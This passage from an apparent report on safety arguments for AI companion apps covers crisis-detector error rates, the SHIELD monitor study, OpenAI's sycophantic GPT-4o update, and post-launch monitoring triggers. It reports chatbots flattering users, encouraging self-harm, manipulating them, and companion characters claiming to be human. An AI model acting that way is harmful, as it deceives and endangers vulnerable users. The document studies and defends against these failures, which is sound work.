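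Crises are difficult to detect because they are rare. At OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, 3,000 of the example app's 2 million users are in crisis in a given week. Suppose the detector flags 90% of people in crisis (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

| | In crisis | Not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 19,970 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 1,977,030 |

Only 2,700 of the 22,670 alerts, about one in eight, are correct. The detector wrongly flags just 1% of people who are not in crisis, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the alerts. For half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be nearly 99.9%.

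This calculation counts each user once a week. If the 99% specificity applied to each conversation instead, the detector would raise about 140,000 false alarms across the app's roughly 14 million weekly conversations, and only about one alert in 50 would be right. A provider that reports specificity should therefore say whether the figure applies to messages, conversations or users.

Whether one correct alert in eight is acceptable depends on what the alert triggers. An automatic response can be worthwhile if it does little harm to people who don't need it. For example, the app could ask users directly whether they are thinking about suicide and offer a helpline, and most of the 20,000 people wrongly flagged could say no and carry on. Locking their accounts would be much harder to justify. If the provider sent the police every time, seven out of eight visits would be to people who were not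 in crisis, and people who already avoid therapists for fear of such a visit would avoid the app too.

If human reviewers spent ten minutes on each alert, they would need about 3,800 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 95 people. They would also read the private conversations of nearly 20,000 people who were not in crisis.

The provider could have a second detector screen the alerts before reviewers see them. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 95% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 3,400 alerts, of which 71% would be right. But the two detectors together would miss 570 people in crisis instead of 300. The second detector would probably also do worse than its test results suggest, because the first would already have filtered out the easy cases.

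### When the response makes things worse

A correct alert can still lead to harm if the app then cuts the user off. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Ni and Yang describe a user who felt deeply understood by a chatbot until an automated warning interrupted a conversation about trauma and self-harm, which left the user distressed and isolated. They argue that people may experience such an interruption as rejection and become less willing to seek help elsewhere.

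They propose a gradual transition instead, in which the app explains its limits before any crisis arises. When it detects a crisis, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's distress and says in plain words which rule applies. It then offers options such as a breathing exercise, help writing to a friend or a plan for calling a helpline, and makes clear that the limit is not the user's fault.

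Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis, based on one user's post and an analogy with psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment. A gradual transition also keeps someone who is in danger talking to a model that may say something harmful, as the companion apps in the Singapore tests often did. One of the suggested closing lines invites the user to come back and continue, which could encourage dependence. The provider could test the idea by randomly assigning people with lower-risk alerts to one of two carefully worded responses, then comparing how many accept help and how they feel the next day.

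### A supervisor for the character's behaviour

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIELD, a system that monitors the companion's behavior, whereas crisis detectors look for danger in what the user writes. SHIELD is an ordinary language model instructed to read each exchange and step in if the companion's reply fosters over-attachment, crosses boundaries, takes part in abusive role-play, manipulates the user or encourages isolation.

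The researchers used language models to write 100 messages, 18 for each of the five problems and 10 harmless controls. They sent every message to five chatbots, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two requests failed, leaving 498 single-exchange conversations. One researcher, who has experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies inappropriate.

SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies, a sensitivity of 59.4% (95% confidence interval 47.1% to 70.5%). It also wrongly flagged about 5% of the appropriate replies (22). Unflagged inappropriate replies made up 5.2% of all replies, compared with 12.9% without SHIELD. With shorter instructions, SHIELD raised fewer false alarms but missed more inappropriate replies. It caught 29.7% of them when the instructions only named the five problems.

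Llama Guard 4, an existing safety filter, caught none of the 64. This is probably the study's most useful result for a provider, because it shows that a filter for conventionally dangerous content can miss emotional manipulation completely.

The test can show that the approach is feasible and allow a rough comparison of filters on the same messages, but it cannot establish how often SHIELD would work in a real app. The 498 conversations come from only 100 messages, so they are not independent, and a single exchange cannot show a relationship becoming unhealthy over months. The differences between chatbots are also unreliable. SHIELD caught 11 of 14 bad replies from one model and 8 of 16 from another, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

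In SHIELD's test, 63% of the alerts were correct, but that figure depends on how common inappropriate replies are. If only 1% of a real app's replies were inappropriate, about one alert in ten would be correct. Ben-Zion and colleagues also did not test whether warnings change what users do, so a flagged reply could still do harm.

### Why layers fail together

Providers often describe their safeguards as layers and multiply the miss rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss 10% of crises, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%, or 3 of the example app's 3,000 people in crisis.

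Suppose instead that 10% of people in crisis disguise what they mean. For example, one writes that she is "finally going on the long trip" and asks her companion chatbot to help her pack. If every layer catches all the plain messages and misses all the disguised ones, the three layers together miss 10% of people, the same share as each layer alone. That is 300 people, 100 times as many as we would expect from multiplying the three miss rates. Even if each layer independently caught a fifth of the disguised messages, the three together would miss about 150 people.

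The combined miss rate of two layers is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the cases the first missed. In the SHIELD study, for example, Llama Guard caught nothing, so adding it to SHIELD would still have left 26 of the 64 bad replies unflagged. The study did not examine what those 26 had in common, so it is unknown whether another kind of filter would have caught them.

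Safeguards are most likely to fail together when they use the same underlying model, similar training data or the same few messages. A mistake about age can also weaken several safeguards at once, because a 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets the adult settings for sexual content, crisis responses and time limits. A provider can make its safeguards less alike by adding one that doesn't depend on the wording of messages, such as a check for sudden changes in when someone uses the app, or a button for asking for help. It should then test the whole system on disguised messages that the developers have not seen.

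### What the app should remember

Some safeguards weaken others. A provider might limit the companion's memory to keep users from becoming too attached, but this can also hide signs of suicide risk. Suppose a user says on Monday that she has been saving up her tablets, and on Thursday that she feels calm and has found a new home for her cat. Together, these messages are good reason for alarm, but an app that kept no record of Monday's conversation might congratulate her.

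The benefit of limiting a chatbot's memory is also uncertain, because memory made little difference to closeness in the Google DeepMind trial. The provider should therefore measure how much a limit reduces attachment before accepting the loss of earlier warnings.

A companion chatbot could forget most personal details but keep a short note of serious warning signs in a separate safety record for, say, 30 days. The crisis detector could read this record, but the chatbot's character could not use it to seem more caring.

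Keeping these notes would create a list of people who may be suicidal, and much of it would be wrong. With nearly 20,000 false alarms a week, up to about 86,000 users could have a mistaken note at any time. The provider would have to delete the notes on schedule, let users correct them and make sure nobody could sell them if the company failed.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Many apps display a reminder that the companion is an AI, and some laws now require one. The reminder can fail if the character contradicts it. In November 2026, Phillips asked characters on several companion apps whether they were human. Two on Character.AI and one on Kindroid said yes. A character on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", although another on the same app said it was not quite human. One on Nomi said it thought it was human and, when Phillips asked further, could not say whether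 it was an AI. Pi, a more general assistant, said plainly that it was an AI.

These are single exchanges by one researcher, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Some of the characters were also playing a part, including one as Oscar Wilde and two who claimed to travel through time. A user who has chosen to talk to Oscar Wilde may want him to stay in character, but the app cannot distinguish a question asked as part of the game from one asked by a user who has begun to doubt the answer. A brief line outside the story would barely interrupt the game and could matter a great deal to a user in doubt, especially one who is developing a delusion about the companion.

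The provider could claim that characters deny being an AI in fewer than 1% of conversations where a user asks if they are one. It could support this claim if testers asked 300 randomly chosen characters, in varied wording and at different points in a conversation, and none denied it. Testers should check the character's answer separately from the fixed on-screen notice, because a character could deny being an AI even while the notice is displayed.

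Even a perfect reminder that the chatbot is a machine protects users only against deception. The widower who talks to his companion for three hours every evening already knows that it is a machine, and a teenager whose companion encourages her to hurt herself may know it too. Ambrose advises policymakers not to rely on warning labels to teach users about harms. Likewise, a provider's safety argument should not count the reminder as protection against self-harm or emotional dependence unless a trial shows that it reduces them.

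## Monitoring after launch and the duty to act on it

Tests and trials describe the app as it was when the provider ran them. P6 is the claim that monitoring afterwards would reveal a failure in time and that the provider would then act. The provider's response can't be taken for granted, because a company can receive a warning and launch anyway.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch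 test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impression against the good test results, and it decided to launch.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users in the A/B test of an update were more likely to come back to the new version every day. That counted in the update's favour, although flattery and manipulation can also bring people back.

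The launch finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They responded quickly, but the failure was unusually visible because users were mocking it in public. Few people would post about their own growing dependence, and at the time OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress.

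The restored version was also too sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases do not show which version, if any, caused the harm.

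Earlier signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The same month, OpenAI and MIT published their finding that the heaviest users fared worst. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks in very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea lapsed for months. Nobody had decided beforehand how much evidence would be enough to justify a change.

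OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems like sycophancy even when A/B results look good, but it remains under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What OpenAI's weekly figures measure

That month, OpenAI also published the best-known monitoring figures for any chatbot, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

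| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each category, had outside clinicians review them, and applied them to a statistical sample of conversations. The post doesn't give the sample size or the detection system's error rates, and those errors matter a great deal when the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk and the system finds 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, the measured share is 0.185%. If a revised definition doubles the false alarms to 0.1%, the measured share rises to 0.235%, an increase of 27% even though the users haven't changed. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable with these.

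We also can't work out from a weekly share how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share is 0.15% if the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8% if they are different people each week. The figures have no breakdown by age or hours of use, and they don't show what happened to anyone afterwards or whether ChatGPT made matters better or worse.

OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in the first two categories and 80% less common in the third. These figures don't show how many bad replies remain, since a fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

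Two later OpenAI posts did not update the prevalence figures. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and announced new tests that simulate long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It reported that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but again gave no starting level.

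OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). It also announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter but gave no breakdown, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. A provider could publish counts of signs of suicide risk on a similar schedule. Whenever it changed its definitions, it could score one stored sample under both the old and new ones, so readers could tell a change in users from a change in measurement.

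### Why press reports cannot give a rate

Without providers' data, outsiders mostly count news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why such counts mislead. Before an incident enters a public database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, record it and report it, and whoever runs the database has to find the report and decide that it meets the criteria. A slow withdrawal from friends hardly ever gets through all these steps, though a sudden death in an English-speaking country may.

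The number of reports equals the number of uses, times the share of uses that lead to harm, times the share of harms that people report. If reports triple in a year, use may have tripled with no change in the chatbot, or a famous lawsuit may have made people more likely to report harm.

Mengesha and colleagues propose measuring use and harm separately. An analyst first writes a precise question that names the subjects, their exposure, the event to count and the period. The analyst then estimates how exposure and harm changed between two periods and classifies the result.

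| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too weak to tell, the result is "unclassifiable".

The main case study examines how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. One news-based database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the automated count of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two general articles, one of them about OpenAI's user statistics.

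The researchers therefore used other data to estimate that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million, respectively, were harmful. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33% while the number of harmful conversations rose, so they classified the trend as mitigating. Their model assigned a probability of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable, and 9.8% to escalating.

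The 4 million is not a credible count of harm. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every platform in both years, so the estimated growth in exposure reflects only growth in users. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in those tests do not represent ordinary use. The direction of the trend is more believable, at least for ChatGPT. The study offers little reassurance about companion apps, whose users and replies may differ.

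Its framing of the question is more useful to a provider, who already has the missing data. The example app's provider could ask in how many crisis conversations with adults each month the user sees a reply that encourages self-harm.

### A monitoring plan for the example app

Providers have no standard monitoring plan to copy. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, records practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods. The plan below covers three indicators, and its figures are invented.

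| | Encouragement of self-harm | Emotional dependence | Serious reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Crisis conversations in which clinicians confirm that the user saw such a reply | People who have failed to cut down and report harm to sleep, work or relationships | Reports linking the app to a death, suicide attempt, hospital admission or violence |
| Denominator | Crisis conversations, about 13,000 a month, estimated from a checked sample of alerts | People who answer a quarterly survey | Monthly users and total hours of use |
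| Sampling | An automated grader reads every flagged conversation and 500 that scored just below the detector's threshold | 20,000 users chosen at random, with follow-up calls to 500 who do not answer | None, because every report counts |
| Human review | Two clinicians read what the grader marks and 200 conversations it passed | A psychologist interviews 50 people who meet both conditions | A clinician reads each report |
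| Breakdown | Suspected minors, 18 to 24, 25 and over; heaviest 5% of users | The same | The same |
| Delay | 3 days | 6 weeks | Weeks or months |
| Trigger | 4 in a month | More than 1.2% of 10,000 answers | 25 in a month, then 30 |
| Action | Restore the last approved model and filter | Withdraw the latest change to persona, memory or notifications | Investigate at 25, restore the last approved version at 30 |
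| Who decides | Clinician on duty | Safety director | Safety director |

At the provider's limit of 1 in 10,000, about 1.3 conversations a month would include encouragement of self-harm. A trigger set at four in a month would then fire by chance about once in two years. If the filter misses as many affectionate messages as the defeater suggests, there will be about ten such conversations a month, and the trigger will almost certainly fire in the first month if the reviewers find them. The 500 conversations just below the threshold are a check on the detector. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when its own system failed to block harmful content, it was usually because the detector had underrated how serious the content was.

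The breakdown can show harm that barely changes the overall rate. If dependence doubled from 2% to 4% among suspected minors, who make up 3% of users, the overall rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points, and the trigger would not fire. The survey would also include only about 300 suspected minors, so the provider should invite more people from the small groups it worries about and set a separate trigger for each group.

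All three indicators cover known hazards. To look for unknown hazards, OpenAI uses AI judges to review millions of conversations for failures, including some that users apparently did not notice. A companion-app provider could run a similar open-ended search and have people read a sample of the results.

An alarm also has to reach someone. Chakarian's *Los Angeles Times* story covers a report that ChatGPT's safeguards for suicidal teenagers failed to alert parents. The provider can test its own alarm with a drill twice a year. An outsider uses test accounts to hold 20 conversations in which the app is made to fail, and measures how long it takes for the person in charge to find out. That person should be able to withdraw an update without the product team's consent, and should record the reasons for any decision not to act after a trigger fires.

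### Where to set a trigger

Suppose the example app's provider receives 20 serious reports in an average month, and an update raises the true average to 30. A trigger at 30 looks like the natural choice, but monthly counts vary by chance. If the reports are independent of one another, the probability of exactly *k* reports in a month with average λ is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Under a Poisson distribution, if the average rises to 30 reports of serious harm a month, a trigger set at 30 has only a 52% chance of firing in the first month. The provider has an 11% chance of missing the change for three months in a row, during which about 30 additional people or families will have reported serious harm. A lower trigger detects the change sooner but fires more often when nothing has changed.

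| Trigger (reports in a month) | Chance of firing in the first month after the rise | Chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52% | 2% | 0.3 |
| 28 | 67% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 25 | 84% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 22 | 95% | 36% | 4.3 |

The right level depends on the action the alarm triggers. Two clinicians can investigate 25 reports within a week, so two unnecessary investigations a year are acceptable if the alarm catches 84% of such rises at once. Restoring an old version changes the companion of 2 million people, and the provider would not want to do that unnecessarily twice a year. The plan therefore has two levels. The investigation can also justify a withdrawal before the count reaches 30, for example if eight of the reports describe the same new behaviour.

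The provider could also add up reports over several months. A trigger at 75 reports in three months would catch about 95% of such rises and give a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary quarters, but each result takes three months. The quarterly trigger makes sense as a backstop for smaller increases that the monthly trigger would miss.

These calculations assume a stable number of users. If the app grew from 2 million users to 3 million, the average would rise to 30 reports without any increase in danger, so the trigger has to rise with use. It should not rise automatically, though, if the new users are younger or spend more time on the app. One news story may also prompt ten families to write in the same week, and such clusters make false alarms more common than in the table. Because a family may take months to find the conversations, the "first month" of increased reports may come well after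 the update.

### Which updates reopen the safety argument

The provider can avoid some of this delay by testing changes before launch. It needs a rule for which changes require new evidence, because a team in a hurry will tend to call its own change minor.

| Change | What the provider redoes before a full launch |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Tests for every hazard, safeguard error rates and a staged launch that measures effects on users |
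| Persona or tone | Tests for flattery, manipulation and crisis replies, and a staged launch |
| Longer memory | The hazard list, tests on accounts with months of history, and a staged launch |
| Filter or crisis detector | Error rates for the whole set of safeguards together |
| Marketing that attracts different users | The description of users, and any evidence that no longer fits them |
| Layout or bug fix that cannot affect replies | An entry in the change log |

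OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. A provider therefore has to test the combination of changes it intends to release. It should also compare each release with the version assessed in the safety case, not just with the previous release, because ten small edits that each make a character slightly clingier could all pass a comparison with the version before.

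A jump in use should reopen the argument too. If an A/B test shows that people return more often or stay longer, someone should read a sample of the conversations to find out why before the company treats it as good news.

### The privacy objection

People tell a companion things they have told nobody else, and this plan has strangers read some of them. Users may reasonably regard that as a betrayal, and if they learn of it, those in danger may stop telling the companion about the danger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Reading messages also doesn't guarantee that users get help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was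 supposed to review.

Sampling partly answers the privacy objection. If the grader marks 300 conversations a month, the clinicians read 500 in total, or 1 in 120,000 of the app's conversations. They don't need names, and the provider can bar them from using what they read for product development or advertising. Software still scans far more conversations, and some users will object to the scanning itself. The provider should explain the scanning in plain words at sign-up, rather than bury it in the terms of service, so that users have a chance to object.

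Donation, in which people choose to hand over their transcripts, suits research on slow changes such as dependence, where a delay of a few months is tolerable. But donors probably differ from other users. A man who believes his companion is being watched will not send his conversations to a university, and someone who has died cannot consent. Donation therefore can't replace sampling for acute hazards.

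Neither method shows what happened to users outside the app. Linking donated transcripts to health records would, and Morrin also wants clinicians to report suspected chatbot-related episodes to a common surveillance scheme. To protect privacy, researchers would work in secure environments, with identifying details kept separately. A trusted third party could do the linking. The provider would send it the identities of consenting users, each with a code number, and the health service would send hospital admissions under a different set of codes. The third party would match the people, delete the names and give researchers a table of app use and admissions. This would keep medical records from the provider and conversations from the hospital. Researchers could then calculate the rate of admissions among consenting users, which they cannot do from press reports. Linking would work less well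 where health records are scattered among many private hospitals, or where users sign up under false names.

Together these methods address most of the objection to safety monitoring. They do not justify letting staff browse conversations to make the product more appealing, so a provider should keep access for safety separate from access for product development.

### Recalls

Some failures will require more than restoring a setting. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) proposes treating companion bots as a public-health problem, especially for children, and shifting the emphasis of legislation from bans to recalls. A recall removes a particular product once there is evidence against it, so harmless apps can stay available, whereas a ban keeps a class of people from using any product of a given class, defective or not.

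Recalling software is much easier than recalling cars. OpenAI withdrew its update from every user in about a day, whereas a carmaker has to find each owner. A provider can also recall only the faulty part. If a user-made character threatens suicide when people try to leave, the provider can remove that character within the hour. It can also switch off a faulty memory feature and leave the rest of the product running.

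But the provider needs a safe version to go back to, and the version OpenAI went back to had a milder form of the same fault. The example app's provider should therefore keep at least one earlier version ready, with its own test results, and rerun the tests whenever it discovers a new hazard.

Users may also grieve for what the provider removes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some people felt they had lost a friend. A companion-app provider could reduce the shock by keeping the character's name and shared history while it removes the dangerous behaviour, explaining the change in advance if the danger is not too urgent, and having trained staff available the week of the change.

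Recalls protect less well against slow harms, because months may pass before anyone has enough evidence to order one. That delay may be acceptable for adults in order to keep an app that helps many of them, but it is harder to accept for children, because there is almost no evidence about them.

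## When a provider's own safety argument deserves belief

The provider of a companion app writes its own safety argument, holds most of the evidence and loses money if a regulator rejects the argument. The argument is credible if an outsider has good reason to believe it despite this. Credibility is different from truth, since a provider may be unable to show that its safe app is safe, and another may persuade a regulator with false figures. If the provider could have produced the same document for a dangerous app, an outsider learns very little from reading it.

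### When self-interest makes companies honest

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers will reveal nearly everything they know about quality if buyers can check whatever a seller states and treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five providers have each measured how many crisis conversations in 10,000 include encouragement of self-harm. Their results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know this range but not which provider has which result, and they prefer whichever app they believe is safest. A provider can publish its result or withhold it, but it cannot lie, because anyone can check.

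| Results of the silent providers | What customers expect of a silent provider | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | The providers with 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | The provider with 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | The provider with 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

Each time the better providers publish their results, customers think less of those that haven't. Eventually only the worst provider has published nothing, and customers can infer its result from its silence.

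This doesn't happen with companion apps, partly because checking takes so long. Reading enough crisis conversations to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 2,500 hours, which no parent can do. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) adds that providers have extensive data on how people use their products, while users, parents and regulators have nothing equivalent.

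A provider may also avoid learning its own result. Suppose only half the providers have run the test, and customers can't tell which half. A silent provider may be hiding a 4 or a 5, or it may be untested, with an expected result of 3. Untested providers make up 50% of the market and those hiding a bad result make up 20%, so customers expect a silent provider's rate to be (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5) ÷ 0.7, or about 3.4. Providers with a 4 or a 5 now do better by keeping quiet.

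Providers have other reasons to stay ignorant. A bad result could come out in a lawsuit or force the provider to change a profitable feature. A regulator can remove the excuse of ignorance by requiring every provider to run the test, but it then needs some assurance that they ran it properly.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a report commissioned by the government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Designers had introduced the underlying flaws in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

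BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review found, in an executive summary reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

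BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much was unresolved. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "Tolerable" without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. A similar duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, but nobody heeded the warning.

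Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made that judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible because the hazard was already on BAE's list. An outsider who asked for the list, rather than assurance that the work was complete, could have seen the gap in an afternoon.

In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military had developed a culture of "paper safety". He complained that safety cases were too long and obscure, that companies routinely outsourced them, and that auditors checked only whether the correct procedure had been followed. His earlier Nimrod review had recommended calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of assuming safety. The Nimrod team had assumed its aircraft was safe after 30 years of uneventful flights, and the provider of a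 popular companion app could easily make the same assumption after millions of uneventful conversations.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that better authors would solve the problem with safety cases. She examined the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, and a reviewer who reads the argument is prone to the same bias.

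Leveson prefers rules that prescribe particular analyses and tests. In a later message, she wrote that a company that has to follow a fixed process cannot choose which information the regulator sees. She also reported that some US companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to avoid such rules.

She also objected that nobody can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might submit to a regulator, and that checking them takes many people. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, whereas the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She pointed out that advocates had not compared safety cases scientifically with other methods, and that civil aviation has an excellent record without them.

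Several defenders accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research suggesting that an unbiased safety case may be impossible. Peter Ladkin disagreed in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the same mailing list. He wrote that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew, and that companies often present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. Tracy White replied in the 2014 discussion that prescriptive rules have their own weakness, because a company can complete every required task without explaining why those tasks are sufficient.

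Hawkins (2025) gives the most practical reply in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. He agrees with Haddon-Cave and Leveson about current practice, but blames how safety cases are written rather than the idea of them. In his method, the person writing the case proposes one level of the argument at a time and must look for challenges to it before continuing. Independent reviewers examine the result, possibly several times, and the writer revisits it when the system changes.

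Hawkins distinguishes challenges that contradict a claim from challenges that weaken the support for it. If the example app's provider claims that its characters never encourage self-harm, a single transcript of one doing so contradicts the claim. The defeater about the clinicians' blunt messages removes a reason to believe that the filter works, without showing that it fails. A provider that records only contradictions will miss many of the weakest steps in its argument, because perhaps nobody has yet collected the evidence that would contradict them.

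Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump, which shows how to use it but not whether it reduces bias. An author can still list easy defeaters and leave out the embarrassing ones, so the independent challenge matters more than the list. Regulators could also combine the two approaches by requiring every provider to run a fixed set of tests, which meets Leveson's point about selection, and asking for an argument about the hazards those tests don't cover. They probably need both for companion apps, since nobody yet knows enough to write a complete set of rules.

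### Safety cases for infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. They resemble consumer software more than aircraft do, because many of their failures come from faulty code and confusing screens. According to Disabled World, companies recalled infusion pumps 87 times between 2005 and 2009, and the incidents reported to authorities included more than 500 deaths.

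The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in April 2010 with draft guidance, which it finalised in December 2014. The guidance recommends, but does not require, that a manufacturer seeking clearance for a new or modified pump submit a safety case covering the pump's hazards.

The FDA seems to have underestimated the difficulty. It originally estimated that a manufacturer would need about 56 hours to complete the report, or one hour for each hazard on the agency's list, and it repeated that estimate in a later notice (FDA, 2014). Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reports that an FDA branch chief judged the first attempts inadequate four months after the draft appeared. The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps* reports that industry was concerned stricter requirements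 might reduce recalls but also delay safer designs. The head of the FDA's review branch acknowledged that safety cases were slowing applications.

It is unclear whether safety cases for infusion pumps benefited patients. MedDeviceGuide counts 11 infusion-pump recalls in the most serious category in 2014, 27 in 2020, 17 in 2024 and 27 in 2025. These figures give no sign of improvement, but they don't show that safety cases failed, because hospitals keep old pumps for years, the number in use changes, and a manufacturer that looks harder for faults may recall more pumps. A fair comparison would need injuries per hour of use for similar pumps with and without a safety case.

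### Safety cases for NHS software

In England, the law requires health software to have a safety case. Under the DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer assesses its product's clinical risks and explains how it has controlled them. Another standard, DCB0160, requires each NHS organisation that installs the product to do the same for its own setting. Any organisation considering a product can ask for the manufacturer's documents and should receive them, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*.

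Few NHS organisations seem to insist on seeing a safety case. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The replies covered 14,747 installations of digital products. Among those for which the organisations gave details, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had no documented safety case. One organisation said that it did not ask for the manufacturer's safety case because suppliers should provide it by default, and that it kept no record of whether they had. These buyers did not treat a supplier's failure to provide a safety case as a bad sign, so suppliers had little to lose by not providing one.

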